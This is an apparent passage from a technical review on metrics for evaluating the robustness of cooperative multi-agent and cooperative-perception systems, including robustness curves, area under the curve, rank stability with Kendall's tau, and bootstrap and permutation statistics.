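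This measure works like gain retained, but with an untrained team in place of a silent one. It handles constants and negative rewards just as well. Its zero point is much lower, so a team that keeps 60% of what training gave it might still do worse than a trained team that doesn't communicate. The measure therefore can't show whether messages help. It also fails when the default team does no better than an untrained one, as could happen under a severe attack. Li and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values when they averaged their results.

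Better training settings improved clean performance by an average of 52.60%. Because of the scaling, this headline figure is probably a percentage of the default team's gain over an untrained team, not of the default team's reward.

### Which measure for which question?

The table below compares most of these measures on the navigation task, with 40% message loss and three ways of sending: one full message, two full messages (at double the bandwidth), and two half-length messages. Measures that need a reference system use the one-full-message system.

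| Measure | One full message | Two full messages | Two half-length messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired score | 55.0% | 86.1% | 31.9% |
| Absolute drop (clean − impaired) | 41.7 points | 10.6 points | 2.3 points |
| NPD | 43.1% | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Gain retained | 55.2% | 88.6% | 92.5% |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 25% | 6% |
| Corruption error | 100% | 31% | 151% |
| Taori and colleagues' relative robustness | 0 | +31.1 points | −23.1 points |

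Half-length messages look best on the four measures that use each method's own clean score as the baseline, and worst on the impaired score and the two measures that compare impaired scores directly. The absolute drop is no more reliable than NPD here, although, unlike NPD, it doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward. The measures can disagree when clean scores differ, but they all rank two full messages above one because those two methods have the same clean score.

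NPD is therefore a reasonable choice for following one system as an impairment gets worse, or for comparing systems with equal unimpaired scores, provided that the score has a true zero. Most published methods do have nearly equal unimpaired scores, which probably limits the trouble NPD's failures cause. When the channel's quality is known, the impaired scores themselves are the right basis for choosing between systems. The break-even drop and gain retained are the measures for deciding whether agents should communicate at all. Corruption error suits averages over impairments of very different difficulty, if everyone uses the same reference. Averaging over tasks with different reward scales is hard to do without some version of Li and colleagues' scaling. Effective robustness is useful for the more academic question of whether a method has done anything beyond raising performance in general,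 but calculating it requires dozens of comparison systems.

*CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, argues that earlier measures don't account for clean performance and proposes a single score that combines relative and absolute losses. However, a reader can't tell from the combined score which kind of loss produced a given value. Xie and colleagues and *MSC-Bench* instead report two numbers, one relative to the model's own clean score and one relative to a reference model. In Xie and colleagues' results, the BEVFormer variant that kept the largest share of its clean score also had a corruption error of 114%, so it made more errors than the reference model, which the first number alone would not have shown.

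Whichever measure a paper chooses, it also needs to report the absolute scores. From the clean score, the impaired score and the no-communication baseline for each condition, a reader can calculate the absolute drop, NPD, the break-even drop and gain retained, and compare the system with any other that faced the same test. NPD alone is not enough for this, because a 43% drop could mean that a team went from reaching 96.7% of its waypoints to 55.0%, or from 10.0% to 5.7%.

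## What does a robustness curve show that one number hides?

A robustness curve plots a team's performance against the severity of one impairment, such as message loss. It shows whether performance falls steadily or holds up to some point and then drops suddenly. A single result, such as a 43% drop at 40% message loss, is consistent with either pattern because it doesn't show what happens at 20% or 60%. Readers can also use the curve to look up performance at the severity their own network or sensors produce.

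### Building a curve

The experimenter tests one unchanged system at several severities of a single impairment, starting from zero, and plots the average score at each. With Bansal and Gangwani's severity levels and episode counts, one curve for one method takes 330 episodes.

Each point on the curve is an estimate, so the curve needs a band around it, and papers differ in what the band represents. Bansal and Gangwani define the curve with confidence intervals, but they shade one standard deviation on either side in their plots. A standard deviation measures how much individual episodes vary. With 30 episodes, a 95% confidence interval for the average would be a little over a third as wide. A reader who mistakes the shaded band for a confidence interval will think the curve is much less certain than it is.

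It is easy to overstate the certainty of a result from driving data. *Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) tested a way of sending only changes between occasional full messages, and by one score it beat a much heavier stream of data by 0.70 points. Resampling single video-rate frames to estimate the uncertainty gave an interval from 0.44 to 0.99. Resampling five-second blocks gave an interval from −0.03 to 1.36, which includes zero. Frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand separate scenes.

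### Slopes, cliffs and floors

At maximum severity in the navigation task, stale memory and bandwidth collapse look like the same fault. Teams reach 2.5% of their waypoints under the first and 3.6% under the second, a difference of four waypoints out of 360. The curves look quite different. The score declines gradually as bandwidth shrinks, but under stale memory it falls off a cliff at around eight steps. Adding a little bandwidth to a poor channel therefore helps a little, whereas refreshing the agents' memory more often helps only if it brings them back to the safe side of the cliff. (The levels are two steps apart, so the test can't place the cliff more exactly than that.)

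Whether performance falls gradually or suddenly probably depends on how the faults are spread across messages. An impairment that ruins only some of the messages tends to produce a gradual decline, because a higher severity ruins a few more. One that affects every message equally can produce a sudden drop, because all the messages become useless at about the same severity.

Too few levels can hide the shape. Under packet loss, the plain method reaches 96.7%, 55.0% and 10.0% of its waypoints at 0, 40 and 80% loss, which looks like a straight line. The results for ResilientComm supply two more points, because its second copy makes 40% loss act like 16% and 80% like 64%. If the second copy is the only difference that matters in this task, the plain method's curve runs as follows:

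| Message loss | 0% | 16% | 40% | 64% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints reached | 96.7% | 86.1% | 55.0% | 21.9% | 10.0% |

The curve is S-shaped. Each percentage point of loss costs about 0.7 points at either end and 1.3 to 1.4 in the middle.

A curve's floor is the level at which it stops falling. In navigation, the floor is roughly the score of a team without messages. In perception under stale memory, the F1 score is 14.0 at 4, 8, 12 and 20 steps, far below the score of a team without messages. So a floor can also result from agents confidently using bad data.

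### The shape depends on the score

Yang, Xu and Yang provide an unusually complete curve for late messages. They used recordings of three cars and a roadside unit with commercial radios, in which the messages from three partners took 893 milliseconds to arrive. At ten frames per second, the receiving car combined its own view with data eight frames old. They varied this delay and scored the detections in several ways. The loosest score requires an overlap of 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes seen from above, and the strictest requires 0.7 in three dimensions.

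| Delay in frames | Loosest score | Strictest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.17 | 21.61 |
| 1 | 62.67 | 17.81 |
| 2 | 57.21 | 16.43 |
| 3 | 52.90 | 16.04 |
| 4 | 50.29 | 15.65 |
| 5 | 48.59 | 15.36 |
| 8 | 46.34 | 14.53 |

The first frame of delay causes more than half of the loss on the strictest score (3.8 of 7.1 points) but less than a tenth on the loosest (1.5 of 17.8), because a passing car moves just far enough in a tenth of a second to spoil a tight match. An engineer who looked only at the strict score would conclude that reducing the delay from three frames to one is hardly worth the effort, although it gains almost ten points on the loose score.

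The curve is also more useful than the result at eight frames because few cars would have exactly that delay. Yang, Xu and Yang estimate that, with the smaller messages in their own data, the delay would be about one frame with one partner, three with two partners and seven with three.

Some sharp drops in a robustness curve come from the test itself. In the same study's model of the radio link, delays come in whole frames, and a stream of updates arrives one frame late once it exceeds 11.2% of the full message size. On a small set of scenes, detection scored 40.84 with updates at 6.1% of that size and 35.46 with updates at 11.3%, so sending more data made detection worse. Larger messages also take longer on a real link, but the delay wouldn't jump so sharply at 11.2%.

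Errors in the partner's position and heading can give the opposite shape, with precision falling slowly at first and then steeply. *CauseCollab* (2026) reports the average precision of late fusion, which shares only finished detections, as 94.3, 84.8 and 56.3 when the standard deviation of the error is 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The second increase in error lowers precision three times as much as the first. Someone who tested only the milder error and extended the line would expect about 75 at 0.4. With a looser overlap threshold of 0.3, the first increase lowers precision by only half a point.

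A flat curve may only mean that the score doesn't measure the damage. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a test with position errors of up to two metres. The area that the agents could jointly see stayed stable, but the share of occupied space that they correctly marked as occupied fell until six agents did only about as well as three.

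### Where cooperation stops paying

A plot of a cooperative system's robustness curve should also show the score without any communication as a second line. In cooperative perception, this is the score of a single car, and it falls as severity rises if the impairment also affects that car's own sensors. The two lines meet where the loss equals the break-even drop. Beyond that severity, the car would detect more by ignoring its partners.

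Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, show that cooperation can help at one level of corruption and do harm at a higher one. They used OPV2V, a simulated driving dataset, and degraded the partner vehicles' cameras while leaving the receiving car's cameras clean. The receiving car alone has an average precision of 38.31, and cooperation with clean partners raises this to 56.81. With partners in fog, it is 38.85 at severity 3 and 37.25 at severity 5, the top of the scale. Under motion blur, the figures are 42.53 and 36.48. For both corruptions, the severity 3 figure is above what the car achieves alone and the severity 5 figure is below it.

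Fog eventually lowers the score by 19.6 points, and 18 of those are lost by severity 3. Cooperation still helps at that severity, but the car keeps only about 3% of the gain that clean partners provide.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called AgentNorm. Many layers in these detectors rescale their inputs using an average and a spread recorded during training. Fog shifts the inputs, so the recorded values no longer fit. One existing remedy, pooled normalisation, recalculates them from the current images of all vehicles. This mixes clean and foggy images, and the receiving car's precision with its own clean cameras falls from 38.31 to 32.04. AgentNorm recalculates the values separately for the partners and leaves the receiving car's unchanged.

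| Method | Clean | Fog, severity 5 | Drop | Motion blur, severity 5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 56.81 | 37.25 | 19.56 | 36.48 | 20.33 |
| Pooled normalisation | 59.17 | 40.65 | 18.52 | 42.90 | 16.27 |
| AgentNorm | 57.85 | 51.98 | 5.87 | 49.83 | 8.02 |

Under fog, pooled normalisation stays above the single-car line of 38.31, and the unmodified detector does not. This comparison is fairer to the pooled method than the size of its drop, which makes it look almost useless. AgentNorm stays more than 11 points above the line under both corruptions. Under occlusion, a black rectangle hides half of each partner's image, and rescaling can't restore the hidden half. AgentNorm falls to 35.63 in this condition, below the line, while the unmodified detector stays above it at 39.92.

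The exact crossing point is uncertain. The fog curve falls by only 1.6 points between severities 3 and 5, so an error of one point in either score would move the crossing by more than one severity level. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. They found the same pattern on real recordings from a car and a roadside camera, where four of five corruptions at severity 5 made cooperation score lower than the car alone. But the detector scored so low on these recordings (10.83 with clean images, 1.65 for the car alone) that they use the result only to check the direction of the effect.

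Position errors can cause the same crossing as bad cameras. Ni, Lei and colleagues (2024) had already plotted it in *Self-Localized Collaborative Perception* on the real-world DAIR-V2X dataset, where existing methods failed to beat the car alone once the errors were large. Lyu and colleagues drew a similar curve on OPV2V. At the largest error, one older method, F-Cooper, falls almost to the single-car line, while their own still scores 74.77. They label the heading error in radians, probably by mistake, because an error of 0.4 radians would misplace an object 50 metres away by about 20 metres, and no detector could match boxes tightly with errors that large.

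*CoAnchor* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests late messages together with position errors on V2V4Real, a dataset of real driving. One of its comparison systems corrects the partner's position and then compensates for the delay. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, that system's average precision is 73.16 with accurate positions. With errors of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, it falls to 60.68, below the 62.19 that the car scores alone.

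The score for "the car alone" depends on the detector, however. Li, Lin and colleagues report 62.19 for one single-car detector and 59.93 for another. When they doubled the delay to 200 milliseconds, the comparison system scored 61.04, which is worse than the first detector but better than the second. The right baseline for a system is the best single-car detector that its builders could have used instead, which here scored 62.19. The comparison system's slight rise from 60.68 to 61.04 under the longer delay is presumably chance, which suggests that a difference of about a point shouldn't count for much.

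It also helps to mark on the curve the range of impairments the system was trained on. On OPV2V, a method called CoST falls from 97.20 to 47.90 under the same combination of 200-millisecond delay and position errors, while a single car scores about 84. CoST was trained only on perfect messages. Several competitors were trained with delays or position errors, so part of the difference between their curves comes from the training data.

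### The area under the curve

The area under the robustness curve (AURC) condenses a curve into one number. The usual method is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them:

AURC = sum of (average of two neighbouring scores × distance between their severities) ÷ (clean score × length of the range)

The bottom of the fraction is the area the team would have if it never got worse. For the plain method in navigation, with scores of 96.7, 55.0 and 10.0 at 0, 40 and 80% loss:

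- from 0 to 40%, the area is (96.7 + 55.0) ÷ 2 × 40 = 3,034
- from 40 to 80%, it is (55.0 + 10.0) ÷ 2 × 40 = 1,300
- the largest possible area is 96.7 × 80 = 7,736

With three points, the AURC is 4,334 ÷ 7,736, or 56%, close to the 57.1% that Bansal and Gangwani get with all 11 levels. The gap is larger for ResilientComm, at 75% with three points and 78.3% with 11, because its curve bulges upward between the points.

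If the axis stops at 40% loss, the AURC of the plain method becomes 3,034 ÷ 3,868, or 78%. Without any change in the team or the data, the method now appears to match ResilientComm's result over the full range. Authors therefore need to fix the range before they see the results and state it next to the number. The unit of the axis also affects the AURC. Instead of the percentage lost, the axis could show the average number of steps between messages that arrive, which is 1 at no loss, 1.7 at 40% and 5 at 80%. On this equally sensible scale, the same three scores give an AURC of 41%.

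Choosing the range and unit of the severity axis implicitly means guessing how often each severity occurs. AURC weights all parts of the axis equally, so over a range of 0 to 80% message loss, half the weight goes to channels that lose more than 40% of messages, which is worse than ordinary robot links.

AURC has the same main weakness as NPD, because it equals 100% minus the average NPD over the range. A flat curve scores 100% however low it is, so the silent team gets 100%. The half-length messages from the equal-bandwidth test get 80%, while the plain method gets 56%. Dividing the area by the length of the range, but not by the clean score, avoids this problem. The result is the average score over the range, which is 27% of waypoints for the half-length messages and 54% for the plain method.

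Averaging AURC over many curves hides still more. Across all tasks and impairments, ResilientComm has an AURC of 75.9% and Full-Comm 73.1%. Each figure is an average of 18 curves, and two of these, both in navigation, account for nearly four fifths of ResilientComm's lead. It leads by 21 points under packet loss (78.3% to 57.1%) and by 18 under asynchronous updates (87.2% to 68.9%). In perception, the two methods are exactly equal.

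The perception figure of 73.0% hides a sudden collapse in two of its six curves. The other four are flat at 100%, so these two, for stale memory and conflicting evidence, must average about 19%. Both end at an F1 score of 14.0, or 14.6% of the clean score. If a curve drops to that level at the first severity above zero and stays there, the trapezoid rule gives 18.9%, and any slower decline would give more. So both curves must collapse fully by the first impaired level, which is two steps of staleness or 4% of observations corrupted. The other nine impaired levels repeat the same score, and the benchmark has no measurements in the narrow range below the first level, where perception fails.

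Earlier work in adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs altered to fool a model, used the same construction. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against the size of the alteration, at nine strengths from 0 to 0.3. They divided the area under each curve by the clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and the length of the range, which is the same formula as AURC. This let them compare classifiers of handwritten digits, whose clean accuracy was about 99%, with classifiers of objects, which reached about 80%. They described the choice of range as an experimental decision.

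Kunhardt and colleagues also warned that the result misleads when guessing earns different scores on the two tasks. Cooperative tasks have the same problem when the silent team earns different scores on them. Averaged over all severities and impairments, Full-Comm keeps about 62% of what communication adds in navigation and only 25% in search. Yet search looks more robust by AURC, with 83.0% against 63.3% for navigation, and also by NPD.

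## Does the ranking of methods survive a change of conditions?

People often read a results table only to pick a method, so the order matters more to them than the scores. If one method beats another on a perfect channel and on every impaired one, the test on the perfect channel is enough to choose between them. Rank stability is the degree to which the methods keep the same order across conditions.

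Two methods swap places when an impairment lowers the leader's score more than the other's, by a margin larger than the original lead. If method A leads method B by 5 points in the clean condition, B overtakes A only if the impairment lowers A's score by over 5 points more than it lowers B's. Mild impairments therefore rarely change the order of methods that were far apart, while methods with nearly equal clean scores can swap easily, sometimes by chance alone.

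### Counting the pairs that flip

The usual measure is Kendall's tau (*τ*), which compares two rankings one pair of methods at a time. A pair is concordant if the same method is ahead in both rankings and discordant if the order flips. With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and *n* methods,

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

A *τ* of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means a completely reversed order, and 0 means that as many pairs flip as keep their order. If there are no ties, (*τ* + 1)/2 is the share of pairs that keep their order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives the example of a *τ* of 0.80, which means that 90% of pairs keep their order.

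The equal-bandwidth test from AgentComm-Bench makes a small worked example. These are the shares of waypoints reached:

| Method | No loss | 40% loss | 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full message | 96.7% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Two half-length messages | 34.2% | 31.9% | 11.4% |
| No messages | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The three methods rank in the same order at 40% loss as with no loss, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 1. At 80% loss, half-length messages rank above full-length ones, but the other two pairs keep their order, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

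That flip is probably not worth reporting, because the gap is only five waypoints out of 360. If waypoints are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +6. A good chance of detecting a true gap this size would require about 650 episodes per method instead of 30, though running them takes only a few seconds in this benchmark. Both methods still beat silence by more than three standard errors, so the test does show that a 62.5-point lead has shrunk until it is no longer detectable.

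Tau is also not very informative with only three methods. It can take only four values, and two random orderings agree perfectly one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five methods.

Tau treats a swap at the top of the table like a swap at the bottom, which is wrong for someone who will use only one method. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an error measure that combines the share of the true top *k* agents that a ranking misses with the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. The measure depends only on finding the winner when *k* is 1, and only on the pairs when *k* covers every agent. A simpler option for a paper on cooperative systems is to report whether first place changed alongside tau.

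### Methods that start level

Bansal and Gangwani recommend rank stability as one measure, and they chart each method's rank under every impairment but do not calculate a coefficient. In the clean condition, all four communicating methods tie for first place in every task. At maximum severity, ResilientComm ranks first in navigation under packet loss and asynchronous updates, and the silent team ranks first in perception under stale memory and conflicting evidence.

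Ties need a modified formula, known as tau-b:

*τ*<sub>b</sub> = (*C* − *D*) ÷ √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂))

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs that tie in each ranking. For navigation at 80% packet loss, the five methods make ten pairs, of which six tie in the clean condition and three tie under loss. The silent team is last in both conditions, which gives four concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so tau-b is 4 ÷ √(4 × 7) = 0.76. This value suggests some instability even though no method has overtaken another.

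The problem is worse for perception, where the silent team ties with the others when the channel is clean. All ten pairs therefore tie, so the denominator of tau-b is zero and the coefficient is undefined. It can't reflect the silent team's lead of almost 82 points under corrupted content, which is among the most important results in the benchmark.

Methods that tie without impairment have no ranking to preserve. Any ranking under impairment is compatible with that tie, so calling the result stable or unstable adds nothing to the impaired scores. The benchmark does contain a reversal in search, where the silent team finds fewer targets than the others on a clean channel but more than twice as many as the plain method under stale memory.

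Near-ties cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. When teams have nearly equal clean scores, as the StarCraft teams of Lee and colleagues do, their ranking partly reflects noise, and some of the order will change in the next condition regardless of the impairment's effect.

### Boats with wrong positions

A recent perception study gives a better test, because its methods perform quite differently before any impairment is added. In *MMUSV-Sim*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of two to four crewless boats that share laser scans to detect other vessels up to 200 metres away. They compared a single boat with five ways of cooperating: early fusion, late fusion and three kinds of intermediate fusion (Where2comm, AttFusion and F-Cooper). They then added errors to the partners' positions and headings, delayed the partners' data, or did both, without retraining any of the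 methods. All ten conditions used the same frames.

The table gives average precision in five of the conditions, with tau calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Clean | Errors of 0.8 m and 0.8° | Errors of 1.2 m and 1.2° | 600 ms delay | 1.2 m, 1.2° and 600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 81.44 | 68.24 | 58.01 | 72.79 | 53.48 |
| Late fusion | 76.93 | 65.55 | 58.98 | 70.08 | 55.12 |
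| Where2comm | 73.63 | 63.80 | 57.18 | 68.65 | 53.76 |
| AttFusion | 70.97 | 60.27 | 54.10 | 65.12 | 49.61 |
| F-Cooper | 68.81 | 58.48 | 51.13 | 59.54 | 45.67 |
| Single boat | 64.11 | 64.11 | 64.11 | 64.11 | 64.11 |
| Tau against clean | | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

Four of the nine impaired conditions, all mild, leave the ranking unchanged. With a delay of 400 milliseconds, for example, each cooperative method loses between 1.9 and 3.7 points, and these losses are too similar to change the order. Under the strongest combined impairment, however, the ranking is almost unrelated to the one under clean conditions.

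The single boat accounts for most of that collapse. It uses no partner data, so its score stays the same while the others fall below it, and it moves from last place to first. Without it, tau for the five cooperative methods is 1 in seven of the nine impaired conditions, 0.80 under the largest position errors and 0.60 under the strongest combination of impairments. Where2comm beats AttFusion and AttFusion beats F-Cooper in all ten conditions. A paper that ranks only cooperative methods would therefore report a rather stable order and miss the condition in which the single boat outperforms them all.

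The study also shows why the top-ranked method should be checked separately from tau. Early fusion still ranks first with errors of 0.8 metres, where tau is only 0.60, but late fusion overtakes it with errors of 1.2 metres, where tau among the cooperative methods is 0.80. Early fusion merges raw scans, and at 200 metres a heading error of 1.2° shifts them sideways by about 4.2 metres.

Late fusion leads there by 0.97 points, but the scores are reported without uncertainty intervals, so a gap this small could be chance. The single boat's lead over the best cooperative method is 5.1 points and grows to 9.0 under the combined impairment, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

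Other comparisons find a stable winner. *mmCooper* (2025) reports that its own method beat all its competitors on two driving datasets, at every tested position error up to 0.4 metres and every delay up to 400 milliseconds. The order did change among the weaker methods. On one dataset, an older method called When2com did worse than a car with no partners once the position error exceeded 0.2 metres. The winner was designed to tolerate these faults, which made a stable result more likely. An error of 0.4 metres is also mild by the standards of the boat study, where it changed nothing either.

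The ranking of trained policies can also change with the type of fault, as it did for MADDPG and MAPPO when the disturbance moved from actions to observations.

### Prisoner's dilemma tournaments with and without noise

The results of comparing only five or six methods depend a lot on luck. The largest body of evidence on rankings under noise comes from game theory, where researchers have run tournaments with nearly 200 competitors.

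In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to what the other did before. Noise flips a player's chosen move with a set probability, which makes it an action impairment. The tournaments are useful here as evidence about rankings but not about teams, because the players aren't a cooperative system. Each tries to score points for itself, and a strategy's score also depends on how noise affects its opponents.

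Noise can change how strategies rank, as Tit for Tat shows. This strategy cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and it won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But when two copies of it meet and noise flips one move, they start taking turns punishing each other. A strategy that sometimes lets a defection pass doesn't get stuck in this cycle.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran the cleanest comparison. They entered the same 176 strategies in a tournament without noise and in one with 5% noise, and repeated each 50,000 times. The median ranks of some leading strategies were:

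| Strategy | Origin | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | Trained without noise | 2 | Not in the top 15 |
| Evolved HMM 5 | Trained without noise | 2 | 7 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | Trained without noise | 2 | 10 |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | Trained with noise | 6 | 3 |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | Trained with noise | 11 | 2 |
| DBS | Designed by hand for noise | 12 | 1 |
| Omega TFT | Designed by hand for noise | 15 | 8 |

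EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, which has the highest average score without noise, chooses each move from a fixed table indexed by opening and recent moves, so a single flipped move can send it to the wrong entry. DBS is designed to distinguish deliberate defections from accidental ones, and it finished first in at least three quarters of the noisy tournaments. But it did not win at 1% noise with its default settings, so a claim that DBS is best under noise needs to specify the noise level.

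Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested a wider range of settings. They drew random groups from 195 strategies and put each group through four kinds of tournament, 45,600 tournaments in total: standard, noisy, with a random ending, and with both noise and a random ending. Of the noisy tournaments, their main analysis kept only the those in which at most 10% of moves flipped, about 1,150. To account for differing group sizes, they divided each strategy's rank by the number of opponents, so that 0 is first and 1 is last, and compared the medians.

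Noise leaves most of the top strategies near the top but reorders them. Nine of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments are also in the top 15 in noisy ones, whereas two unrelated lists of 15 from 195 strategies would share about one. Among those nine, 25 of the 36 pairs reverse order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.39. The two tournaments by Harper and colleagues also share nine of their top 15, with 21 of the 36 pairs reversed.

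These negative values exaggerate the instability because they cover only strategies that do well in both conditions. Every pairing of one of these with a strategy that does badly in both would have counted as agreement, so tau for all 195 strategies would surely be much higher. For a paper that compares a few strong methods, though, the changes in order among the top strategies are what matter.

Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no strategy performs well in every kind of tournament, though they allow for a few exceptions. Their table suggests a milder conclusion. Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 is among the top four in all four kinds, although it never has the best median. Its median normalized rank is never worse than 0.048, which would be about tenth place in a full field. DBS's median of 0 in noisy tournaments shows only that it won at least half of those it entered, though they infer that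 it won them all.

### Evidence that rankings hold up better than scores

Ndzomga reached a more reassuring result in March 2026 when testing whether a language-model agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict its result on all of them. The study covers eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a language model its tools and memory and runs it as an agent.

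Predicted scores became much less accurate when the agents differed from those used to fit the prediction. The share of variation in scores that the prediction explained (*R*²) fell from 0.90 to 0.65 for agents with a new scaffold and to 0.54 for random splits of the agents. Predicted rankings lost little accuracy, and the rank correlation (tau) never fell below 0.80 under the best way of choosing tasks.

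We can generally expect this because a change that lowers all scores by a similar amount makes predictions of the scores wrong but leaves the ranking the same, as the 400-millisecond delay did with the boats. In AgentComm-Bench, too, ResilientComm still beats the plain method at 40% loss when messages are lost in bursts instead of independently, though its lead shrinks from 31 points to 10.

However, the study is weak evidence about impairments because it tested the agents without any. Each agent's partial and full results come from the same runs, and the selected tasks also count towards the full score, which makes the two rankings more similar. The agents, 101 of them on the largest benchmark, also differ a lot in ability, so most pairs are easy to order. The result supports running fewer tasks to rank agents under fixed conditions, but it doesn't show whether the same ranking would hold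 with 30% of messages missing.

### Training runs, episodes and conditions

A score for a trained team varies for two reasons. Episodes differ, and so do training runs, because the same method trained from another random seed produces a different team. If the standard deviation is *r* between runs and *e* between episodes, a test with *R* runs and *E* episodes per run has the standard error

√(*r*²/*R* + *e*²/(*R* × *E*))

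Suppose that *r* is 11 points, as in one of the less stable results from Lee and colleagues, and that teams win about half their battles, which makes *e* 50 points. One run tested for 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 11.1 points. Five runs tested for 200 episodes each use the same total number of episodes but have a standard error of 5.2 points. Testing a single run for a million episodes would still leave a standard error of 11 points, because the extra episodes measure that one team more precisely but give almost no information about the method that produced it. Even with five runs per method, two methods would have to differ by about 17 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

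The hand-written agents in AgentComm-Bench don't learn, so there only the episodes matter.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, find the same kind of limit in public leaderboards for language-model agents. They split the variation in scores into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations, using data from 22 benchmarks. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the differences a ranking is meant to capture:

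reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *A*/*t* + *B*/*s* + *E*/(*t* × *s*))

*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *A* the variance from models suiting particular tasks, *B* the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and *E* the remaining variance. The test uses *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces the effect of *A* and *E* on the models' average scores, but only adding scaffolds reduces the effect of *B*.

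On nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. The lowest value came from a web-browsing test, where infinitely many similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of how far scaffolds agree are very uncertain, but rankings of systems were clearly more reliable than rankings of models. This is consistent with the results of Ndzomga, who ranked complete systems on seven of the same nine benchmarks.

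For cooperative teams, conditions take the place of scaffolds. If methods differ in average performance as much as they differ in which conditions suit them (*M* = *B*), the reliability of a general ranking from one condition can't exceed 0.50, however many episodes it includes. Testing three conditions raises this limit to 0.75. The limit doesn't apply to a claim about a single condition, such as "best at 20% packet loss".

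### Shared seeds and intervals

Testing every method on the same episodes makes comparisons more precise. Bansal and Gangwani use the same 30 seeds in every condition, so every method runs on the same 30 layouts. If two methods' scores correlate at 0.8 across episodes, pairing them cuts the standard error of their difference by more than half, as much as running five times as many episodes would. Pairing also helps when comparing one method's clean and impaired scores, so experimenters should test each trained team in every condition instead of training new ones.

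Pairing methods by seed can fail without anyone noticing. A method that sends two copies of each message uses twice as many random draws for packet loss as one that sends a single copy. If the channel and the environment share one random-number generator, the two methods will soon be playing different episodes despite the shared seed. Giving the channel and the environment separate generators prevents this.

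The bootstrap gives intervals for scores, drops and ranks together:

1. Draw training runs at random from those available, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Within each run, draw episodes the same way, using the same draw for all methods and conditions that share seeds.
3. Recalculate every score, NPD, rank and tau from this new sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each quantity is its interval.

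Everything has to come from the same draw because a drop depends on two related scores, and their separate intervals can't be combined into one for the drop. In reinforcement learning, the practice of reporting such intervals for a handful of training runs comes largely from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues.

In the equal-bandwidth example at 80% loss, the half-length messages would lead in roughly seven out of ten resamples, again treating waypoints as independent. Tau would be 0.33 in those resamples and 1 in most of the others, so its interval includes both values. If a paper reported only "tau = 0.33", readers wouldn't know that the data are consistent with both a reversal and an unchanged ranking.

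The bootstrap is unreliable with only three training runs, because they allow just ten different resamples and the resulting intervals are too narrow. A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a gap as large as the real one. With three runs from each of two methods, the six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 0.10, however large the gap. The test needs at least four runs per method to reach the 5% level.

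Making many comparisons further increases the number of runs needed. Five methods make ten pairs, and in ten conditions that is 100 comparisons, of which about five would look significant at the 0.05 level even if all the methods were equally good. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. For ten pairs the first threshold is 0.005, so the permutation test needs at least six runs per method.

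### Tiers instead of ranks

Public leaderboards can rank agents without anyone checking whether the differences between them are real. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, as of September 2026. The scores span 3.6 points, and none of the 45 pairs differs significantly. Their test would usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between adjacent agents is 1.4.

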